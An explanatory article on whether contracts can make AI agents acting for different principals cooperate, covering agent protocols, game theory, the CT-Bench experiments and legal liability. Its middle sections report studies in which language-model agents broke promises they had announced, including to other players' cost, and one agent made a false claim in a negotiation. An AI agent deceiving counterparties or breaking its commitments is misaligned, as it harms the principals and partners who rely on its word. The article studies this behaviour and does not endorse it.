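# The limits of contracts as a means of cooperation among AI agents

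## What a contract between AI agents is

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and negotiates, buys, sells or does tasks with little supervision. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. When two agents act for different principals, both sides can often gain by cooperating, as when one agent does a piece of work and the other pays for it. But either agent can also take what the other has handed over and give nothing back. People usually deal with this problem by writing a contract, and it is natural to expect their agents to do the same. Economists have studied for decades when contracts make cooperation safe. Their basic models assume that the parties pursue their own interest and think ahead, which does not require the parties to be human.

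### How agents come to trade with one another

Before one agent can hire another, it has to find one. In April 2025 Google announced an open standard for this, the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A). A year later more than 150 organisations supported it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) describes an exchange. An agent offering a service publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, the formats it accepts and how a client must identify itself. The client's agent reads the card and sends a message. The hired agent either answers at once or opens a task, which moves through fixed states such as "working", "completed" or "failed". It can also pause the task to ask for more information, which leaves room for bargaining during a job. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A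 joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports live use in supply chains and financial services, and on Huawei's devices, where the built-in assistant hands long tasks to agents inside apps.

In June 2026 Mastercard announced Agent Pay for Machines, a network meant for transfers between AI agents that are too small for ordinary card payments. *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* (Weiss, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys data from a website piece by piece. The principal sets spending limits and a program enforces them. Mastercard (2026) also guarantees that sellers are paid what they are owed. Much of the announcement describes business that does not exist yet, such as a delivery agent that pays for freight, a loading bay and temperature readings as a shipment moves along its route.

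AI agents can already negotiate sales of real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave each of 69 employees an agent and $100 to spend. The agents posted items for sale, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language, and no one could intervene once the market opened. They made 186 deals worth a total of just over $4,000.

Agents also pass work on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes an agent that breaks a large job into parts and, for each part, does the work itself, gives it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, or hires an agent it has never dealt with. The hired agent may hire another in turn. Some trades between agents would have no close counterpart among people, because the sums are too small to be worth anyone's time. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two personal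 assistants are trying to book the same holiday flat for the same dates. One gives way in return for money, which it can spend on a request its user cares about more.

A fall in transaction costs makes such trades possible. These are the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, writing terms, checking performance and settling disputes. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of search, contracting and enforcement. Enforcement is the hard part, because a program can release a payment instantly but only on a condition it can check.

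### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose three agents each have 5 tokens and simultaneously decide how many to contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by half and is then split equally among them. If all three contribute everything, each ends with 7.5 tokens. But each token an agent contributes returns only half a token to it, so each agent does better by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do. If one keeps its 5 tokens while the others contribute all of theirs, it ends with 10. Since all three can work this out, they keep their tokens, and each ends with 5 instead of 7.5.

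This is a one-shot game, in which the parties deal with each other only once. Repetition can change the result if the players do not know which round will be the last. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among AI agents, builds this condition into its tests. Many deals between agents that find each other through a directory will have no second round.

A promise to pay in doesn't change the three agents' payoffs if they can make and break it without losing anything, so each agent still has the same reason to keep its tokens. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk.

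Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether the language models that run these agents keep such promises. Nine models played six games, including the token game. In each scenario, the researchers told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its move. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Many of these departures harmed nobody, such as when a player dropped a promise to take on a burden that another player would take on anyway. Where a model could gain by harming the group, it did so 38.4% of the time.

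Even the lower figure calls for caution. The experimenters assigned the announcements, so no model broke a promise it had chosen to make. They also prompted each model to maximise its payout. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest. Still, a firm may well tell its purchasing agent to get the best result it can, and 38.4% would not reassure a supplier deciding whether to spend money on the strength of that agent's word.

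In most deals one side moves first, and we can predict the result by reasoning backwards. Suppose a buyer's agent can pay 6 in advance for a dataset worth 10 to its principal. Once paid, the seller's agent can either produce the data at a cost of 3 or send nothing. If both do their part, the buyer gains 4 and the seller gains 3.

The seller moves last. Once it holds the 6, it ends with 3 if it delivers and 6 if it doesn't, so it doesn't deliver. The buyer moves first. If it foresees this, it walks away, because it would lose 6 by paying and gets 0 by walking away. That 0 is the buyer's outside option, which is what a party gets if the deal does not go ahead. The seller's outside option is also 0, so both end up with 0.

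The two plans, "do not pay" for the buyer and "if paid, send nothing" for the seller, form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This means that each party's strategy is its best choice at every point of the game, including points that are never reached. The buyer never pays, so the seller never acts on its plan, but that plan must still be its best choice if the buyer did pay. This requirement rules out bluffs. The seller can say it would deliver, but once paid, delivering would cost it 3 and gain it nothing.

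### What enforcement changes

An enforceable contract is an agreement whose terms a court, a platform or a program will carry out, or whose breach it will penalise, even if a party objects. In the dataset deal, such a contract could require the platform to take the 6 back from the seller and return it to the buyer if no data arrives. The seller then ends with 3 if it delivers and 0 if it doesn't, so it delivers. The buyer can foresee this, and the trade goes ahead. Neither party has to be more honest than before, because the refund makes delivery the more profitable choice for the seller. *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize organisation's summary of the 2016 economics prize for contract theory, gives the regulation of future actions as one important reason for drawing up contracts.

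A common way to build such a guarantee into software is escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money and releases it when a stated condition is met. Project Deal used a simpler arrangement. Anthropic promised the volunteers beforehand that they would get to make the exchanges their agents had agreed, and it paid out each person's $100 only afterwards, as a gift card, plus or minus the value of what that person had sold or bought. Buyers could not fail to pay, because Anthropic held the money. The market worked well, but it had a trusted enforcer, and the participants were colleagues who would see each other again.

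### What the enforcer can check

Even a willing enforcer can act only on what someone can prove to it. Economists therefore distinguish observable facts, which the parties to the contract see, from verifiable facts, which they can prove to the enforcer so that payment can depend on them.

Suppose an agent commissions a market study from another agent over A2A. The hired agent is what Rijo calls opaque, meaning that the client sees only what it returns and not its reasoning, memory or tools. The client therefore cannot observe how much work went into the study. It can observe the study itself, and may see at once that it is shallow and leaves out the main competitor. Proving to a platform that the study is *too* shallow is harder, because the platform can verify from the record only that a file arrived on Tuesday and that the hired agent reported the task as "completed".

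Tasks differ greatly in how easily their results can be checked. Tomašev and colleagues put computer-checked code and mathematical proofs at one end, where an automatic check can replace trust, and open-ended research at the other, where the client needs either an agent it can trust or costly oversight. What can be checked also depends on who enforces the contract. A program can confirm that a payment arrived for almost no money, but it cannot weigh testimony. A court can hear an expert witness, but it is too expensive for a three-dollar job.

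Contracts also differ in how much of the future they cover. A complete contract specifies, in enforceable terms, what each party must do in every event. Some small deals come close, such as when an agent rents a computer by the second. If the machine fails, the charge stops, and if the agent finishes early, it pays only for the seconds it used. A meter records everything that determines the price, so there is little else to dispute.

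An incomplete contract leaves some events without enforceable terms. Suppose the same agent orders a year of daily price data gathered from a retailer's website, and in the fourth month the retailer blocks automated visitors. If the contract doesn't cover this, it is unclear whether the supplier must find another source, refund the remaining months or keep charging. A contract can also be incomplete while appearing to cover everything. If a clause requires "thorough" research but no enforcer can tell thorough from careless, the supplier has no enforceable duty to be thorough. The economist Oliver Hart laid the foundations of the theory of incomplete contracts, as UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) recounts.

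### A tool for one buyer

The example used from here on comes from *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), and its numbers come from an earlier laboratory experiment with people. A supplier's agent can adapt a tool to one buyer. In one of the paper's scenarios, the tool is a seawater treatment unit, which the agent can adapt to fit the filter collars in the walls of one aquarium's tanks. All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

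Adapting the tool costs the supplier 8 and raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22, so the net gain is 22 - 10 - 8 = 4. The 8 is a relationship-specific investment, which is spending that is worth more with one partner than with any other. In this case it is worth nothing with any other partner, because the tool has no value to anyone but the buyer.

Both sides gain if the adapted tool's price exceeds the plain tool's by more than the 8 it costs the supplier to adapt it, but less than the 12 it adds in value for the buyer. Suppose the plain tool sells for 5 and the adapted one for 15, and handing over the tool costs the supplier nothing. Without adaptation, each side gets 5. With it, the supplier gets 15 - 8 = 7 and the buyer gets 22 - 15 = 7.

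A contract that set the price at 15 if the supplier adapts the tool and 5 if it doesn't could not be enforced, because the buyer can see whether the tool was adapted but a court cannot verify it. A supplier that had done nothing could claim the 15, a buyer with an adapted tool could insist on paying 5, and the court could not tell who was lying. This is an assumption of the example, and it would be false for some tools. Where a cheap test shows whether the tool fits, the price can depend on the result.

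The same deal can go wrong in other ways. The buyer's agent may agree to pay 15 when its account is empty and no person or firm is liable for the debt. Or the aquarium may replace its tanks halfway through the work, which neither agent foresaw and the contract does not cover. The unverifiable fit is a third weakness, and it would remain even if the buyer had the money and the aquarium kept its tanks. Finally, the buyer may be free to reopen the terms. Once the supplier has spent its 8, the buyer can offer a new price of 1. The supplier ends up at -7 if it accepts and at -8 if it refuses, because nobody else wants the tool.

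## When enforceable contracts are enough

A contract with none of these four weaknesses can do more than save a single sale like the aquarium deal. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proved that, under conditions like these, contracts lead self-interested agents to the largest total reward available in a very broad class of games.

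### A contract as a transfer of reward

Reward here means the number that an agent tries to maximise. In the paper's definition, a formal contract is a rule that moves reward between agents, depending on the state of the world and the agents' actions. The transfers must add up to zero, so the contract does not by itself change the total reward. Every agent remains free to act as before, because the contract changes only the reward each agent gets from each action.

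The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the first agent's reward.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | -1, -1 | -3, 0 |
| First defects | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |

An agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 0 instead of -1 if the other cooperates, and -2 instead of -3 if the other defects. So both defect and each gets -2, although each would have gotten -1 if both had cooperated.

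Now add a contract under which a defector pays 1.5 to a cooperator. If both defect, there is no cooperator to pay.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | -1, -1 | -1.5, -1.5 |
| First defects | -1.5, -1.5 | -2, -2 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whether the other agent cooperates (-1 against -1.5) or defects (-1.5 against -2). Game theorists call such an action dominant, and an agent can choose it without guessing what the other will do. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect, since an agent gains 1 by defecting. When both agents cooperate, nobody pays anything.

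Both agents will also sign the contract. Suppose one proposes it and the other accepts or rejects it. The second agent gets -1 if it accepts and -2 if it rejects, since they then play the original game, so it accepts. The proposer can work this out in advance, and it also prefers -1 to -2, so it proposes the contract.

A self-interested proposer can do better still by adding a clause under which the other agent pays it a fee of 1 in every outcome. Because the fee doesn't depend on what either agent does, both still cooperate, but the proposer now ends with 0 and the other agent with -2. The other agent would also get -2 by refusing, and a fee of 0.99 would make signing slightly better for it than refusing. Christoffersen and colleagues find that, in general, the proposer takes the whole gain from cooperation. The theorem concerns the size of the total payoff, so an efficient result can still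 be very unequal.

### The theorem and its proof

The general result is a theorem about Markov games, in which all agents act at each step, each receives a reward, and the next state depends on the current state and their actions. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. If all accept, the contract's transfers apply throughout the game; otherwise, they play without it. If every agent can observe the state and the actions, and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the agents' total reward.

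The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Let W be the largest total reward that the agents could reach together. Each agent except the proposer can reject the contract and take what it would earn in the original game. Nobody signs for less than that, so the proposer can end with no more than W minus the sum of these outside options.
2. Take a plan of action that reaches W, and write a contract that fines any agent that departs from it. Suppose that rewards per step lie between 0 and R_max, and that an agent values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of the same reward now. All it could earn from now on is then worth at most R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + ..., which equals R_max/(1 - γ). A fine of that size takes away everything it could gain by departing. If R_max is 1 and γ is 0.9, the fine is 10.
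3. Use further transfers to leave each of the other agents slightly above its outside option. They all accept.
4. The proposer can therefore get as close as it likes to the limit in step 1. If it got less than that limit in some equilibrium, it could switch to a better proposal, and then this would not have been an equilibrium. So it must reach the limit, which is possible only if the total is W.

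The fine works like the payment of 1.5 in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that departs from the plan pays the fine no matter what the others do, so no agent has to trust the others before following the plan.

The theorem is unusually strong because it covers every equilibrium, so no bad ones remain. *CoopEval* proves only that a better equilibrium exists under contracts, repetition, reputation or mediators, and bad equilibria may exist beside it.

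### What the conditions require in practice

Full observation is easy to arrange in a simulation, where one program records every move. It is much harder between firms, because a client that hires an agent over A2A sees only what the agent returns. But Step 2 still works as long as any departure from the chosen plan leaves a trace that the contract can act on, a property that Christoffersen and colleagues discuss as detectable deviations. A timestamp shows a late delivery, for example, but a careless search may leave no trace. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, shows that richer sets of contracts raise total reward even when agents observe only part of the state. This is a reason to make more facts checkable even where full observation is impossible, though total reward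 may still fall short of the maximum.

The enforcer must also be able to collect a fine for any action in any state, and the fines in the proof can be very large. When γ is 0.99, the bound is 100 times the largest single-step reward. An agent that holds 20 dollars cannot credibly promise to pay 2,000, and few principals would put that much in escrow for a small job. Smaller fines often suffice, as 1.5 did above, because the true gain from cheating is usually far below the bound, but whoever sets the fine has to know roughly what that gain is.

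If only one agent is allowed to propose, it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. When agents exchange messages freely, either can reply with a counter-offer. A platform could allow only one to propose, but it would then be deciding who gets the gain. The proposer also needs to know the other side's outside option, because if it asks for too much, the other side will refuse and neither will get any of the gain.

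Finally, the agents agree to a contract once, before play, and its terms hold to the end. On an open network, either agent can send another message to try to reopen the price, as the buyer could in the aquarium deal.

### When several agents can make promises

The theorem depends on there being only one proposer. Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample in which it fails once two agents can propose. Economists had found this problem much earlier. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) studied players who can each announce, before a game, binding promises of the form "if these actions are played, I will pay you this much". The outcome can be wasteful even when everyone knows all the payoffs, promises are free to write, and enforcement is perfect.

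In the main example, two players each decide whether to contribute one unit to something they both enjoy. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. Contributing a unit costs the contributor 5.

| | Second contributes | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| First contributes | 2, 2 | -1, 4 |
| First does not | 4, -1 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, neither agent contributes. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Contributing then no longer leaves an agent worse off, and it becomes an equilibrium for both to contribute, which gives each a payoff of 2.

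But the first player can do better by making a different promise. Suppose the second player's promise stays the same and the first promises 1.1 for every contribution, whoever makes it. If the first player doesn't contribute, the second earns -1 + 1.1 = 0.1 by contributing and 0 by not contributing, so it contributes. The first player then gets 4 - 1.1 = 2.9, compared with 2 under the matching promises. (If it contributed as well, it would get only 2 + 2 - 2.2 = 1.8.) The players' total falls from 4 to 3.

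The second player can reason in the same way. Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as what it could secure if it alone could make promises, which here is 3 for each player. With two players, an outcome can last only if each gets at least its solo payoff. The largest total here is 4, so the players cannot both get 3, and mutual contribution does not survive. In the remaining equilibria, the players randomise over what they promise, which wastes part of the gain. Small changes in the payoffs can change this result. Suppose both players get 3 when both contribute and 1 when neither does, and a lone contributor gets 0 while the other gets 4. The solo payoffs are again 3 each, but cooperation now gives each player as much as manipulation could, and promises can sustain it.

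A promise to pay can serve as a threat. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of two drivers heading for each other. If the first swerves and the second goes straight, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2, which is the best total. If only the second swerves, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both go straight, each gets -10. The first driver now promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. Swerving would then leave the first driver with -19 if the second went straight, so the first driver does better by going straight whatever the second does. The second driver therefore has to swerve. The first driver never pays the 20 and gets 2 instead of 1, but the total drops from 3 to 2.

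In both examples, the harmful promise took effect without anyone having to accept it, whereas Christoffersen and colleagues give every agent a veto. *Efficient equilibrium side contracts* also supports the importance of acceptance. It finds that players can reach any actions with the largest total payoff when they make binding offers both for payments and for accepting or rejecting them, and the resulting contracts depend on one another. Geffner and colleagues study a vote, held after all promises are made, that cancels them all unless every player approves. They consider such a vote usually unrealistic because it lets players annul each other's binding contracts, but a platform hosting both agents could write it into its rules.

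Their main proposal needs no such vote. Players commit in rounds, with a cap on how much each can promise per round, and go on to another round only if all agree. Suppose a joint project would give one player a payoff of 10 and the other -3, and both get 0 without it. With a cap of 1, the first player promises the second one more unit in each of six rounds, and they end with 4 and 3. If either deviates, the other stops the process. A single round can shift so little that going without the project is still an equilibrium, so the player who deviated loses its share. As with most such results, this shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents would find it. Geffner and colleagues suggest publishing the procedure together with a default split.

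Jackson and Wilkie find that a third party also helps, even one with no moves or stake in the game. With only two players, the first can promise to pay a large sum if it misbehaves, but the second can cancel this commitment by promising the same sum back. With a third party, the first player can promise that sum to each of the others, so the second would have to pay back twice what it receives to cancel the commitment. The promise is in effect an escrow deposit, and it allows two players to sustain any efficient pair of actions that both prefer to an equilibrium of the original game.

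So whether enforceable contracts are enough also depends on the rules for making them. An open board where any agent can post binding offers to reward others is close to Jackson and Wilkie's setting, and enforcing every offer there does not guarantee efficient results.

### Agents that learn to use contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues also tested contracts on reinforcement learning agents, which start with no strategy and learn by trial and error. These early experiments used agents much simpler than today's language models, in groups of two, four and eight, with five training runs each. In Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only while an agent cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where agents have picked too many. Other tests used a public-goods game and a traffic merge.

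A contract can address these problems, for instance by making the apple pickers pay the agent that cleans. The paper reported that agents with the contracting stage learned socially optimal behaviour. Learning to contract was itself hard, because an agent can judge an offer only if it has played under similar terms, and there are many possible terms. Haupt and colleagues later designed a training method to deal with this.

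Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that the researchers in these experiments had fixed the form of the contract, and the agents bargained over a parameter in it. A purchasing agent built on a language model, however, would have to write its own terms.

### CT-Bench: language models write their own terms

Wyse and colleagues built a test for this called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each move uses up a chip that matches the colour of the square entered. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the neutral squares. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that fails scores nothing.

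On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can finish alone. On another 20, the mutually dependent boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip. The researchers told each model to be selfish and to cooperate only if doing so would strictly benefit it. They also gave it a best route for each player, so that the test measured deal-making more than route-finding.

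In the main version of the game, players can only agree to spend chips on a number of each other's later moves, rather than swap chips immediately. A player may refuse when the time comes, and one that has already crossed the squares it needed help with has no selfish reason to keep its promise.

The contracts were meant to close this gap. Before the first move, the players had up to eight turns to agree on one, and the researchers tested three forms:

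- In the coded chip contract, the players agree who will pay for which squares. A separate language model, the judge, turns the agreement into a structured list, and both players must approve it. A program then moves the chips automatically, and a player that cannot supply a promised chip scores zero.
- In the natural-language chip contract, the players negotiate in the same way, but nobody writes a list. The judge rereads the whole conversation at each turn and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move.
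- In the coded points contract, each player promises up to 20 of its final points to the other if it reaches the goal.

Six models played: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of LLaMA 4 and two of Qwen 3. Averaged over all models and boards, Wyse and colleagues report these results:

| Contract | Joint reward as share of maximum | Both players finished | Players agreed a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
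| None | 0.77 | 60% | |
| Coded, chips | 0.89 | 79% | 80% |
| Natural language, chips | 0.75 | 57% | 87% |
| Coded, points | 0.78 | 62% | 92% |

The rise from 0.77 to 0.89 came almost entirely from three models. Qwen-3-30B, which broke 94% of its promises without a contract, went from 0.52 to 0.82, Qwen-3-235B from 0.66 to 0.90, and GPT-4.1 from 0.72 to 0.88. The other three had scored between 0.84 and 0.97 without a contract and hardly changed.

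Games between different models show the same pattern. On the mutually dependent boards, GPT-4.1 averaged 0 when it moved first against Qwen-3-30B without a contract, and 54 with the coded chip contract. An equal split of the largest possible joint reward would give each player 70. Against Haiku 4.5, which kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, the coded contract lowered GPT-4.1's score from 69.5 to 60. A contract helps most against a partner that would otherwise cheat, and a rigid list of squares can be slightly worse than a promise when the partner is reliable.

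The points contract comes closest to the formal definition, since it transfers reward when a stated outcome occurs, but it barely helped. If Blue needs one red chip and that chip is worth 5 points to Red, a promise of 10 points if Blue finishes would leave both better off. The models signed such contracts readily, but only 10% of asymmetric boards ended with both players scoring more than they could have without dealing with each other. The theorem assumes that agents act on the incentives a contract gives them, and these models often failed to. Moving the chips automatically worked better because the models had less to work out.

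The split of the gain also departed from the theory, which predicted that Red would take most of it because Red opened every negotiation and, on asymmetric boards, had the better outside option. Under coded chip contracts, Red's score did not rise significantly, while Blue's average score rose by 68%. In about half of those contracts, each side covered the same number of squares. Red did better when the players bargained over points. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red asked for 20 points for its help and settled for 18, giving no points in return. Information also affected the split. On asymmetric boards, GPT-4.1 playing Red secured a net 12.9 points when each player could see the other's position, chips and best route, and 5.1 when neither could.

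### Why the natural-language contracts did worse

The comparison is clearest on the mutually dependent boards. Both players finished on 61% of these boards with no contract, 79% with a coded chip contract and only 46% with a natural-language contract.

The agreements were about equally good under both forms, covering about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 for each player. But each player needed two chips from the other, so the players usually had to make further deals during the game. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4 with a coded contract, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with a natural-language contract. When a model declined to deal, it gave the existing contract as its reason 74% of the time under the coded form and 94% under the natural-language one. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on an agreement that did not cover enough.

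A short list of squares may make the gaps easier to see than a long conversation, though the experiment did not test this. Drafting was error-prone. In one negotiation over a coded contract, Red offered a red chip for a blue square in its first draft and left out a square that Blue had to cross in its second. Blue caught both mistakes but insisted that it could finish alone, which was false on that board.

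Bad judging seems a less likely cause. The researchers found three errors among 1,155 moves that the judge approved under natural-language contracts (0.26%). They checked only approved moves, so they would have missed any move that the contract covered but the judge rejected.

Coded terms helped much less in a second version of the game, where players could swap chips on the spot and so didn't have to rely on promises. Average joint reward there was 0.81 without a contract, 0.84 with coded chip terms and 0.73 with natural-language terms. Most of the benefit of coded terms in the main version therefore came from enforcing promises when there was a delay before the promised chips were handed over.

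The six models are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may draft better terms and notice what an agreement leaves out. Except in games between different models, each model played against a copy of itself, and most played each board once under each contract. When GPT-4.1 played each board five times, the ranking of the contract forms stayed the same, but the share of games in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points under natural-language terms. The game also favoured contracts, because the squares never changed colour after the players had signed and the program that ran the board could take every point from a player that failed to deliver.

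## Who can be held to an agent's contract

When a customer's agent on an open network does not pay, the supplier has to find a person or firm that owes the money and can still pay it.

### Software can make a contract but cannot owe money

Most U.S. states have adopted a common statute on electronic transactions. Under its rule on automated contracts, which the Massachusetts General Court enacted as *Section 14*, two parties' software, or "electronic agents", can form a contract even if no individual reviewed the agents' actions or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds the condition that the software's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but as the technology company TinyFish notes, the act does not explain what makes an action attributable.

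An AI agent cannot itself be held to a contract under current US law. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that a program cannot own property, take on obligations or pay damages, so liability has to fall on a user, a developer, a platform or some other legal person. Which of them must pay is unsettled, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, which predicts no single answer.

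The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), is a template that countries can enact. Under it, the parties may agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is, for instance by accepting a platform's rules. Without such an agreement, the action counts as that of the person who used the system for that purpose. To identify this person, a court can look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person cannot disown the action merely because the result was unexpected.

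Suppose the aquarium told its agent to pay at most 12 for the adapted tool, and the agent agreed to 15. Under the model law, that agreement is the aquarium's own act. Now suppose the agent dropped the decimal point from 15.00 and agreed to 1,500. Under an optional article, the supplier cannot rely on the agreement if the aquarium could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the aquarium did not expect it.

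Attribution only identifies the person behind an act. Other rules, such as those on mistake, determine what that person owes. The model law also leaves to other law any claim the aquarium has against the company that supplied its agent.

### Instrument, agent or legal person

The law of agency governs employees and brokers who act for someone else. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's current restatement of that law, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) against applying it to AI agents. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) sets out the argument. Legal agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. A legal agent owes loyalty to the principal and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. Software is not a person and has no assets. DeMott therefore regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by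 its developer and deployed by its user", however independently it operates.

The difference matters when an agent exceeds its instructions. If a human employee had agreed to 15 against orders, the aquarium would normally be bound only if its own conduct had led the supplier to believe that the employee could accept that price. Lawyers call this apparent authority. DeMott thinks the doctrine could help to establish liability when firms hold out AI tools to the public. Mik replies that it may be redundant, since the user of a tool is already liable for what the tool does. The doctrine also requires the customer to see two parties, a principal and an agent, but in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. Mik expects the doctrine to be even harder to apply when two AI agents deal with each other.

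Applying agency law to AI agents would also have side effects. The law treats principals as knowing the material facts that their agents know, so a court might treat a firm as knowing everything its software had processed.

Other scholars would keep the agency framework. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply described a state of mind, and that courts can attribute the conduct of "non-personal agents" to human principals. Lee, in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, would adapt agency law to account for developers, who keep influencing an agent's actions while it acts for a user. These views mostly lead to the same result for the supplier, which is that the aquarium owes it the 15.

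The case for giving agents legal personhood is strongest when no owner can be found to sue. An agent may run on rented servers and pay from a digital wallet, so that its contracts can't be traced to any person or company. An agent's lack of a human mind does not rule out legal personhood, which legislators have long granted to companies. With this status, an agent could own a fund, and a creditor could sue it directly.

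Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that nonhuman legal persons such as companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder, and legal status would not provide one. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the debate should be about enforcement.

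Legal status could even leave a creditor worse off. If the agent were the only debtor, the aquarium could put 10 in the agent's account, let the agent sign for 15, and keep the rest of the aquarium's money out of the creditor's reach, much as shareholders can with a limited company. A legislature could require every agent to hold enough capital, but it could do that without making the agent a legal person. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a register of AI agents and argues that the law needs ways to identify who is responsible and, where money is at stake, to ensure funds are available for disputes.

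### When a penalty stops working

Let g be what a party gains by breaking a contract, F the amount a court would order it to pay, and p the chance that the other side finds it, proves the breach and collects. A party that cares only about its average profit has no reason to break the contract if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

p × F ≥ g

But nobody can lose more than they have. If the court can reach assets worth A, the condition becomes

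p × min(F, A) ≥ g

where min(F, A) is the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose the buyer's agent has received the adapted tool and owes 15 for it, so the gain from not paying is 15. The supplier has a 60% chance of collecting. The table shows how much the buyer can expect to lose by not paying.

| Court orders the buyer to pay | Expected loss if the buyer has 100 | Expected loss if the buyer has 10 |
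|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 30 | 18 | 6 |
| 300 | 60 | 6 |

An order to pay only the 15 owed does not deter even the richer buyer, since it avoids paying four times in ten. An order for 30 does deter it, although courts in common-law countries often refuse to enforce agreed penalties far above the actual loss. No order deters the buyer with 10, because the court would have to be able to take at least 15/0.6 = 25. Lawyers call a party with too little to lose "judgment-proof".

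The supplier can recover from the account only the money left when the court acts, so a balance of 25 at signing gives little protection if the principal can empty the account the next day. An operator can also delete the agent and start the same software under a new name. If the supplier can trace the debt to the aquarium, the new name makes no difference, because the aquarium's own assets are still within reach. If it cannot, the operator loses at most the old balance and the cost of setting up again, and the new agent starts without any bad reputation the old one had.

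Even a wealthy, identifiable principal is not always enough. When a job is too small to be worth suing over, p may be close to zero whoever the debtor is. The condition also assumes that someone weighs the penalty before acting. A penalty on the aquarium influences its agent only through the software, instructions and limits that the aquarium chooses, and the agent may still make a mistake. Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not govern AI agents effectively.

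### Better records

One way to raise p is to make the deal easier to prove. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, does this for purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while its user is away:

1. The user approves a set of limits, such as a maximum price, on a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model. The signed limits are called an open mandate, and they name the key with which the agent will sign.
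2. The agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs it.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate for this particular order and sends it along with the user's open one.
4. The merchant's software checks the order against the limits and refuses it if it does not fit. The firms that handle the payment check a separate payment mandate.
5. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

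The fourth step prevents some breaches, and the signatures make it hard for anyone to deny later what they approved. But software can check only precise limits. An earlier version of AP2 gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. The merchant may ask the user to choose among the available seats, or may sell the cheapest tickets that meet the criteria. Software can easily check the price limit, but the records would not show whether the agent should have insisted on better seats.

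It is also unclear who bears the cost of a wrong purchase. The earlier version lists the evidence for several kinds of dispute. If an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the order, the user's signature shows that they accepted blue. If the agent buys the blue shoes on its own, against the user's signed instructions, comparing the instructions with the order reveals the mismatch. But each payment network sets its own rules on liability. The designers want responsibility to fall on a user, merchant or card issuer in most cases, but the protocol does not determine which. Version 0.2 leaves out the details of dispute resolution and the case in which one shopping agent delegates a purchase to another.

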